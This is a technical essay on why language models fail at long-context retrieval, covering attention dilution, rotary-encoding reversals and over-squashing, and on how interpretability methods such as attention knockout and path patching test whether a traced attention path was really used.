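The top 5% is a loose threshold for a long text. If a link takes up 16 tokens, a text of 32,000 tokens has 2,000 links, and the correct one could rank 100th and still count. The heads may therefore have still ranked the correct link high without singling it out. The measurements also cover only the second of the four steps in each path.

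A method intended to correct this problem runs while the model generates its answer. Before each new token, it averages the attention of the retrieval heads and blends this with the average from earlier steps. It then selects the smallest set of tokens that accounts for 95% or 97.5% of the blended attention, up to 8,192 tokens. Finally, it adds log β, where β > 1, to the scores of these tokens in every head and runs the model again.

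Adding log β to a selected token's attention score before the softmax multiplies its weight relative to the unselected tokens by β. If β is 4 and the method selects only the target, the effect is the same as removing three-quarters of the other tokens. In the table, this would raise the target's weight at 128,000 tokens from 2.3% to 8.5%, which is its weight at 32,000 tokens.

For Qwen3-8B at 128,000 tokens, this improved scores on MRCR and on LongBench v2, a set of long-document tasks, by up to 25% relative to the unmodified scores. The method needs no training and doesn't tell the model which tokens are relevant, so the gain is evidence that the retrieval heads had found useful text that the model wasn't using enough. It doesn't prove that dilution caused the original errors, because boosting relevant tokens could also help if the errors had another cause.

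Dilution is easy to miss in a path plot. A heatmap that scales its colors to the strongest cell would look much the same for a weight of 2.3% as for one of 75%. Stream could hide the problem completely, because pruning raises the weights of the links that remain. If it kept only the target's 32-token block and five others, the target's weight in the last row of the table would rise from 2.3% to 94%, and the pruned model might retrieve a fact that the dense model missed. To detect dilution, a researcher needs to compare the target's actual weight in the dense model with its weight in a successful run at a shorter length.

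### Rotary encoding can change which token wins

A target can also lose attention because its score changes with distance. Many current models represent position with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. When a head compares a query with a key, the score depends on the content of both and on the distance m between them. If we leave out the starting angles, it is

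S(m) = Σₙ zₙ cos(mωₙ)

where zₙ comes from the content of pair n and ωₙ is the speed at which that pair rotates.

In an example from *RoPE at the End of Its Rope* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) with settings like those of Llama 3, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions completes more than 5,200 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of one.

The fast-rotating pairs can change which of two tokens a head scores higher. Suppose that at distance m the target's score is 3 cos(m) + 1 and a distractor's is 2, where the constant terms come from pairs that hardly rotate. At distance 0, the target scores 4 and the distractor scores 2. If both tokens are at distance 3, the target's score is −1.97 and the distractor scores higher, although neither token's content has changed. Over a long text, the distractor scores higher at about 61% of distances.

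Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal. They take two keys whose order is known at distance 0 and define the probability of reversal as the share of distances in the text at which that order flips. They place both keys at the same distance from the query, which isolates the effect of the encoding. In a real prompt, the keys would be at different distances, so their actual order could differ.

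A head that relies on slow pairs avoids these reversals but has trouble telling neighboring positions apart. Wu and colleagues measure this with

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / √(Σₙ |zₙ|²)

which is the change in score when a key moves by one token, relative to the overall size of its components. If g(m) is below a chosen threshold, they call the head positionally insensitive at that distance. Suppose a head uses only one pair, which turns by 0.0001 radians per token. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, g(m) is about 0.00001. Such a head may find the right passage but be unable to select the token immediately after a particular word.

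The two weaknesses are hard to fix together, because the fast pairs that distinguish neighboring positions also cause the reversals. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a head with a given difference in scores can't avoid both problems beyond some context length. The result applies to one head in one layer. In a real model, some heads could match content while others track exact positions, so the theorem doesn't set a maximum context length for the whole model.

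The researchers examined Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources to see which weakness affects which tasks. They saved the queries and keys from each task, calculated how the attention scores would change at other distances, and ranked the settings by semantic stability and by sensitivity to position. In both models, reasoning tasks were relatively prone to semantic reversal, and retrieval tasks with several keys were relatively prone to positional insensitivity. The models' overall rankings had a correlation of 0.66. The rankings differed most for tasks that ask for the item next to a target, which were among the three settings most prone to reversal in Qwen but ranked 34th to 38th in Llama.

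These comparisons among the 49 settings don't show that reversals are rare in retrieval tasks, or that a reversal caused any particular wrong answer.

The researchers also adjusted the fast pairs without retraining the models. They weakened these pairs or stopped them from rotating in the half of the settings most prone to reversal, and strengthened them in the other half. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25.

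However, they tried several adjustments in each setting and reported the best result on the same examples. This selection probably explains some of the gains, especially in settings with few examples. Even with this advantage, more than a third of Qwen's settings and about a third of Llama's didn't improve. The results would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen the adjustments on one set of examples and tested them on another.

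In a trace, semantic reversal should appear as a strong edge from a distractor and a weak one from the target. The raw scores distinguish it from dilution, in which the target still has the highest score but receives a small share of the attention. After a reversal, another token has a higher score. A researcher could recalculate the target's score for a shorter distance, using the query and key from the failed run. If the target then has the highest score, the positional encoding is a likely cause.

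Positional insensitivity is harder to see, because the head attends to roughly the right place. In a RULER needle, it might attend to "is" instead of the number that follows. With blocks of 32 tokens, both tokens would probably be in the same block, so a Stream plot would show the same edge whether the head attended to the right token or its neighbor.

### Information fades between layers

Even when a head attends to the target and passes its content to a relay position, that content may fade before it reaches the output. The vector at a relay position has a fixed size, but it may have to represent information from thousands of tokens. Over-squashing is the loss of sensitivity to individual inputs when too much information passes through too few vectors. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, which also pass information between nodes.

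Barbero and colleagues explained attention sinks using a limit on sensitivity, which describes this effect because every small attention weight along a path lowers the limit. If a relay position spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and the output gives the relay a weight of 0.5, the path has a factor of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Adding a second relay that also attends evenly to 100 positions reduces the factor to 0.00005.

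The proof treats attention weights as fixed, so the theorem would not capture a transfer like the early one in the "Anna Oslo" example, even if the answer depended on it completely.

An upper limit is also informative only when it is small. If each of 32 layers can amplify a change by a factor of 1.5, the limit's other factor, Cᴸ, is about 430,000. The path with a factor of 0.005 could then amplify a change more than 2,000-fold without violating the limit. Within that limit, training can make later layers respond strongly to a weak signal. It can also produce retrieval heads that attend sharply to the target and bypass the crowded relay. The theorem therefore describes a way information could be lost without showing that a trained model loses it.

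Rounding can erase a weak signal. Many models store their internal states in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.008. If a component of the residual stream is 1 and the needle adds 0.003 to it, the sum rounds to 1, and later layers can't recover the difference from that component. Other components may still carry the information.

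There is much less direct evidence for this kind of failure than for dilution. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B, but that experiment did not test whether the model then failed to retrieve a fact. To establish that information was lost on the way, a researcher would have to find it at a relay in a failed run and show that it was missing or too weak at the output.

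A trace of such a failure should show a clear edge from the target to the relay. The target's contribution should then shrink in later layers, either because the output attends weakly to the relay or because other content dominates the relay's vector. Detecting this requires measuring the target's contribution at each step, since a plot that only marks links as present or absent could show the same complete path as in a successful run.

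### The evidence arrives but the answer is wrong

Some models can repeat all the relevant text and still answer incorrectly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to about 30,000 tokens between them. The evidence was always in one piece at the start of the prompt, which should make it easy to find. They separately tested whether the model could recite the evidence and question exactly and whether it could solve the problem.

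With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B recited everything perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, as many as with the short prompts, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. On a simpler task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell by 59 points from 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

These results show that the model could retrieve the evidence, but not that it did so while solving the problem. In the recitation test, the prompt asks for the text directly, and the model can copy it one token at a time. To add three numbers, the model may have to find all of them with little written reasoning in between. An attention head could succeed at the first task and fail at the second because the query is different. A stricter test would trace the model's internal states while it solves the problem.

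Du and colleagues also tried to remove the distraction caused by the added text. In one experiment they replaced it with spaces, and in another they masked it so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Performance still fell in both. Dilution can't explain the drop in the masked version, because attention is spread over the same tokens as in the short prompt. The main difference is the distance between the evidence and the question, so position encoding is a likely cause.

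Distance can't explain everything either, because performance also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question. The added text could still take attention away from the evidence in that position. The two experiments therefore seem to need either different explanations or a third cause that applies to both.

The effect also varies widely among models. With 30,000 spaces, Gemini and GPT-4o still answered every addition problem correctly, and Gemini scored 6.2 points higher on math problems than without the spaces. Claude 3.5 fell 67.6 points to 14.6% on the multiple-choice questions. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may often have failed to give a valid answer instead of reasoning badly. These models are much older than GPT-6 Astra, and the results may not apply to current ones.

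A model can fail to use information that is available in its context. In one example, the prompt gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question about x3. The model writes that x2 equals 100, but a few sentences later it writes that it doesn't have the value of x2 and can't calculate x3. By then the value is in the model's own answer, close to the output position, so the long distance to the original text can't have made it inaccessible.

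Du and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model recite the relevant evidence, then giving it that text and the question in a new, short prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results on RULER by up to 4%. The method also changes the information path, because the recited text becomes the source for the final answer. A trace of the second prompt can therefore show how the model used the evidence, but not how it found it in the original context.

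Another way to separate finding the target from using it is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the target's location from the model's internal states. If the probe works on prompts the model answers incorrectly, those states contain the location. That wouldn't show that the model used the location, because a probe can learn to read information that no later layer uses. The retrieval heads in DySCO provide somewhat stronger evidence, since their attention is part of the model's own computation. They often ranked the right link highly even though the model chose another.

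### Why the attention plot can look the same

Suppose a model has to add 12, 7 and 30. In one run it correctly answers 49, and in another it wrongly answers 59. In both runs, the heads at the output position give each number a weight of 0.3. A plot of these weights would be identical for the two runs, and so would any paths built from them.

The mistake could have come from a later step. The feed-forward layers may have combined the numbers incorrectly, or another part of the text may have raised the score for 59. The value vectors may also have represented the numbers slightly differently, since they can differ even when the attention weights don't.

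A useful comparison of a successful and a failed run would include what each head wrote to the output position and how each later layer changed the scores of the right and wrong answers. If the runs match until a certain layer, the researcher knows where to look for the cause. If they never match, something may have gone wrong earlier, even though the same heads attended to the same places.

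## How can one test whether a traced path was really used?

Two runs of a model can have the same attention plot but end in different answers, and very different attention weights can lead to the same answer. In 2019, this started a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the dispute as a response to the many attention plots that followed transformers and BERT.

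### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that to count as a faithful explanation, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then combine the results in a single attention layer.

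For the first condition, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to a word would affect the prediction. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between the rankings was 0.37 for movie reviews and 0.20 for questions about news articles. It rose to about 0.65 and 0.48 when a simpler network processed each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement because each position already holds information about other words before it reaches the attention layer.

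For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacements highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. They concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" would be misleading. One exception was recognizing diabetes from a patient's record, where changing the weights did change positive predictions, probably because a few words decide such cases. Retrieving a needle is closer to this task than to judging the tone of a review.

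Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model's attention weights aren't independent of its other parts, since training shapes them together. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that finding a second one doesn't make the first false.

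Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. On movie reviews, one such model scored 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. But a simple network that saw each word in isolation scored 0.700 with the alternative weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights on every word. This suggests that the original weights had captured something about which words matter.

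Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different attention weights can support the same prediction, and that this should worry anyone looking for the one faithful interpretation. They find attention easier to defend as a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a reader but may not match the model's computation. Plausibility isn't enough for tracing retrieval, because the aim is to find which route the model used.

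Evidence from classification may also overstate the problem for retrieval. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an alternative model did not produce different attention weights for question answering or inference between sentences.

### What changes with several layers and value vectors

Jain and Wallace's concern about mixed information applies to every transformer layer after the first. Tracing paths through all layers only partly addresses this concern, by showing which earlier positions could have supplied the information.

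Including value vectors partly answers the objection about alternative weights. Kobayashi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changing BERT's large attention weights on the [SEP] marker doesn't affect its predictions. The value vectors at [SEP] are so short that the marker contributes little even when its weights are large, so changing those weights makes little difference.

Value vectors can't show which path was used when two positions supply the same content. If a needle appears twice and both copies have the same value vector, a head can split a total weight of 0.6 between them in any proportion without changing its output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes this general problem as non-identifiability, meaning that many sets of weights give the same prediction. Value vectors also don't show whether a later layer used the content or whether another route supplied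 it as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection matters more in models with more layers. Changing the attention weights in layer 5 changes the vectors from which layer 6 computes its weights. Editing one layer while keeping the attention patterns of all later layers fixed may therefore create a combination that the model would never produce.

### Blocking attention edges

The most direct test removes an edge and checks whether the answer changes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this attention knockout. To stop position r from reading position c, they change the corresponding entry in the attention mask:

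M(r, c) = −∞ for every head in the layer

The softmax then gives c a weight of zero. They do this in several neighboring layers at once and slide this window through the model to find where the transfer matters.

Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They tested about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, blocking attention across windows of 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers and 5 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced that probability by 35–45%. Information about what kind of fact is needed therefore seems to reach the last position before that position retrieves the fact from the subject.

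In a needle test, a researcher could first block the output position from attending to the target. If the model still answers correctly, it doesn't need the direct route, but it may use a relay. The researcher could then block either the relay's attention to the target or the output's attention to the relay.

When attention to a target is blocked, information can still travel through positions that remain open, so a small drop in performance doesn't mean that the target was unimportant. Blocking also increases the remaining attention weights, as Stream's pruning does, so a wrong answer could come from the extra attention to other text rather than from the missing information.

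The results also may not carry over to other models. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers contribute most to adding facts at the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled whole attention and feed-forward modules in Qwen models and found that early attention layers contributed more at the subject's last token.

### Patching states and single paths

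Patching changes what an edge carries and leaves the edge in place. It needs two prompts, for example a RULER prompt with the number 12345 and an otherwise identical one with 67890. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

- In noising, the researcher runs the 12345 prompt and inserts an internal state from the 67890 run. If the model no longer answers 12345, it needed the original state.
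- In denoising, the researcher runs the 67890 prompt and inserts a state from the 12345 run. If the model now answers 12345, that state was sufficient to bring the answer back.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Suppose two routes each deliver the number and either is enough. Noising one route has no effect, because the other still delivers 12345, while denoising either one could restore the answer. If the model instead needs two pieces of information that arrive separately, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one does not restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the first case to an OR gate and the second to an AND gate.

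Denoising a late state also restores everything that went into it. For example, copying the final vector at the output position will bring back 12345 in any model, but it doesn't show which route the number took.

Patching a component normally affects everything after it. To test a single path, researchers use path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied to the heads that complete sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. For the proposed relay through block 18 in Stream's plot, the sender would be a head that reads the needle from block 18. The receiver would be a later head in the output block that reads block 18. The test takes three steps:

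1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the 12345 prompt again with the sender's output from the 67890 run. Hold all other heads at their 12345 values, recompute the feed-forward layers and normalization, and record what the receiver now computes.
3. Run the 12345 prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's state with the recorded one, and measure the change in the answer.

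Holding the other heads fixed in the second step prevents the sender from influencing the receiver through them. If the answer changes, the content that traveled from this sender to this receiver affected it.

### Cutting a path and keeping only that path

A path is necessary if cutting it makes the answer fail, and sufficient if keeping only that path preserves the answer. To test sufficiency, researchers usually leave the path unchanged and replace the activations on every other path with those from another prompt.

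Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, used such a test on the standard account of induction, the mechanism behind the "Anna Oslo" example, in which an early head's output lets a later induction head find the token to copy. The researchers studied a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. They kept only the paths in this account and fed all other paths into the two induction heads with text from a random document. They scored the result as

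share explained = 1 − (average change in loss with only these paths kept) / (average change in loss with none kept)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The standard account explained only 28.2%. Its parts had looked better separately, with 64.1% for the paths that supply content, 53.3% for those that supply keys and 48.7% for those that supply queries. Adding paths that pass on a position's own token through other heads raised the total to 48.6%, and letting the heads use several preceding tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the heads also tended to repeat earlier words regardless of context. Including the paths for this habit brought the total to 73.5%.

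The standard account left out most of what these heads did, although it was sensible and the attention patterns supported it. A plot of only the paths it described would not have revealed the omission.

Stream's search for k accepts only masks that let the model produce two correct tokens, so every plotted mask has already passed a sufficiency test. Success on the same prompt is therefore not further evidence that a mask captured the model's route. The test also applies only to the mask as a whole. At k = 6, the 92 pruned heads of Gemma 3 1B keep 16,284 links in total, and the three dense layers keep all of theirs. The route marked in red is a small part of this mask, and nobody has shown that it would be sufficient alone.

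A fair test would freeze the mask and apply it to new prompts with the same layout but different numbers and filler sentences. With this mask, the model should retrieve the new numbers far more often than with random masks of the same size. The random masks should also keep the three dense layers and the links that most heads use anyway, such as those to the first block and to neighboring text, because they would otherwise be too easy to beat.

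The other option is to use a new measure. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of measure matters in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. They used a variant of information flow routes to extract subgraphs of different sizes from ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages of about 40 words. They then ran each model with only the selected edges and compared its probabilities for all possible next tokens with the full model's. About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token. With 1%, the subgraph recovered 40–60% of the probability mass, and recovering more required about ten times as many edges.

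A subgraph can therefore produce the right token while leaving out much of the computation behind the full prediction. For a Stream mask, a researcher could measure how much higher the pruned model scores 12345 than a distractor's number, or check whether it retrieves all five digits.

### How tests can mislead

Removing a head can understate its effect because the model may compensate. In the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, disabling a head that writes the name causes backup heads to write it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which such compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit would seem to add only 0.6 when removed. Researchers can generally prevent this compensation by freezing the other heads at their normal values, much as Kamath and colleagues froze attention patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

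An intervention can also put the model into a state it never encountered in training. The usual example is zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros. The guide to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Adding noise to the input can have the same effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When all the attention heads received a version of the prompt with random noise added, the rate fell to 26.9%. When they received a prompt with a different number, the rate stayed at 88.1%. The noise had damaged the model's ability to recognize that a number should come next, which is unrelated to how it uses the first number.

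Using a second prompt avoids much of this damage, but the result depends on how the two prompts differ, as the "greater than" example showed for GPT-2. If only the needle's number changes, patching can trace the number but not how the model finds the right needle, because that process is the same in both runs. If the key changes so that the needle no longer matches the question, patching can trace that process. Replacing the whole needle with filler changes both the number and the key, so their effects are mixed together. The three comparisons could highlight different heads and all be correct.

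Patching only part of a state can also make an unused path look used, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose a state has two components. The first is 1 in the 12345 run and −1 in the 67890 run, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the answer but is 0 in both runs. Patching only the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the 12345 run into the 67890 run changes the state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer may change because the second component is now active, although the model never used that component to carry the number. Replacing the whole state would give (1, 0) and correctly show no effect.

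The measure can also produce a false success. In the earlier example, D, the preference for the original answer, was 4 in the original run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that destroys all information about both numbers might bring D to 0. The formula would give a restored share of 0.5, although the patch restored nothing. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' scores separately. They also warn against relying on accuracy alone when exploring, because a route may contribute a lot without deciding any single answer.

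Finally, several different explanations can pass the same test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a number from each of five routes and outputs the majority value. Any three routes are sufficient, which gives ten possible sets. Corrupting any three also changes the answer, so all ten sets pass a necessity test as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise says that patching a set of components may change a model's behavior without that set being the only mechanism. A tracer that reports one of the ten sets has found routes that work, but which set it reports may depend on the search.

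### Testing a plot with two routes

Stream's plot suggests that the needle's information reaches the output through blocks 18 and 19 (route A) and through the last blocks of the prompt (route B). To test whether the model uses a route, one can replace the information it carries with information from a prompt whose needle contains a different number. The question is the same in both prompts, so the model loses only the right number. Blocking attention to the last blocks would be a worse test, because they probably contain the question and the model would lose that too.

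The researcher would cut route A, route B, and both. The controls would be cuts to random routes from the needle to the output through other blocks, with the same number of edges in the same layers and similar attention weights. Cutting both A and B removes more edges than cutting one, so its control must also remove more.

The following numbers are invented. They give the percentage of 200 prompts that the model answers correctly, compared with 95% when nothing is cut.

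| Possible result | Cut A | Cut B | Cut both | Cut one random route | Cut two random routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant routes | 94 | 93 | 15 | 95 | 94 |
| Only B works | 95 | 18 | 17 | 94 | 94 |
| Both routes needed | 31 | 27 | 14 | 95 | 93 |
| No effect | 95 | 94 | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| No special role | 52 | 49 | 21 | 50 | 22 |

In the first row, either route is enough, so a researcher who cut only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the second, the plot contains one working route and one that the model doesn't need. In the third, each route may supply information the other lacks, such as different digits of the number.

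The last two rows both suggest an artifact. If cutting A and B has no effect, the model doesn't need the links marked in the plot, and the number must reach the output some other way. If cutting random routes does just as much damage, A and B may carry information, but there was no good reason to single them out in the plot. With 200 prompts, the sampling error at 95% accuracy is about 1.5 points, so a difference of one or two points means little in any row.

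Accuracy alone can't show how the redundancy works. Suppose the model's preference for the right number is 6, and it answers correctly whenever the preference is above 0. If each route adds 4, cutting one leaves 2 and cutting both leaves −2. The model always used both routes, but either was enough. If cutting one leaves 5.5 and cutting both leaves −2, the routes don't simply add up, and one may be compensating for the loss of the other. To check, the researcher can cut route A while holding the heads of route B at their normal values. If the model then answers incorrectly, route B had taken over only in response to the cut.

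The researcher should also run the test in both the pruned and the dense model. If cutting both routes breaks retrieval in the pruned model at k = 6 but not in the dense model, pruning has made the routes important by removing the alternatives. Stream leaves the first three layers dense, so the number may have spread to other blocks before masking begins. To check this, the researcher should cut every edge out of the needle's block from layer 4 onward. If the model still answers correctly, the plot starts too late to show how the number left the needle.

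### Restoring a path in a failed run

These tests explain how a model succeeds. To explain why a dense model fails when nothing has been pruned, a researcher would need the matched-prompt comparison described in the discussion of Stream's plot, ideally with at least a hundred pairs, each containing one success and one failure.

Any consistent difference between their routes should also remain when the tracing method changes. The researcher could repeat the analysis with blocks of 16, 32 and 64 tokens, with several values of k or several thresholds, and with a few tokens of padding at the start. Because block numbers change with block size, the comparison has to use token positions. A route that appears only with 32-token blocks is more likely to come from the method than from the model.

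The decisive step is to restore the missing path in the failed run and see whether the answer recovers. Copying a late state from the successful run could simply insert the answer, so it is safer to restore only the attention weights on the missing edges and let the heads read the failed prompt's own content. If the two prompts contain different numbers, a correct answer must then come from the failed prompt's needle.

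Restoring random edges of equal weight is a control. Suppose that restoring the missing path repairs 40 of 100 failures and restoring random edges repairs 6. The missing path would then be a likely cause of about a third of the failures, and the rest would need another explanation. If the two repair rates were similar, the repairs might come from extra attention of any kind.

Published studies have carried out parts of this design. Geva and colleagues blocked edges, but only for prompts that the models answered correctly. Cheng and colleagues restored a transfer that they had broken themselves. Tan and colleagues traced natural failures without restoring a path. *DySCO* comes closest to a repair. It improved long-context scores by raising attention to the tokens that retrieval heads had selected, but it did so in every head, so the result can't show which path had been missing. None of these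 studies, nor Rosser and colleagues' comparison, combines matched natural failures, a stability check and the restoration of a specific path.
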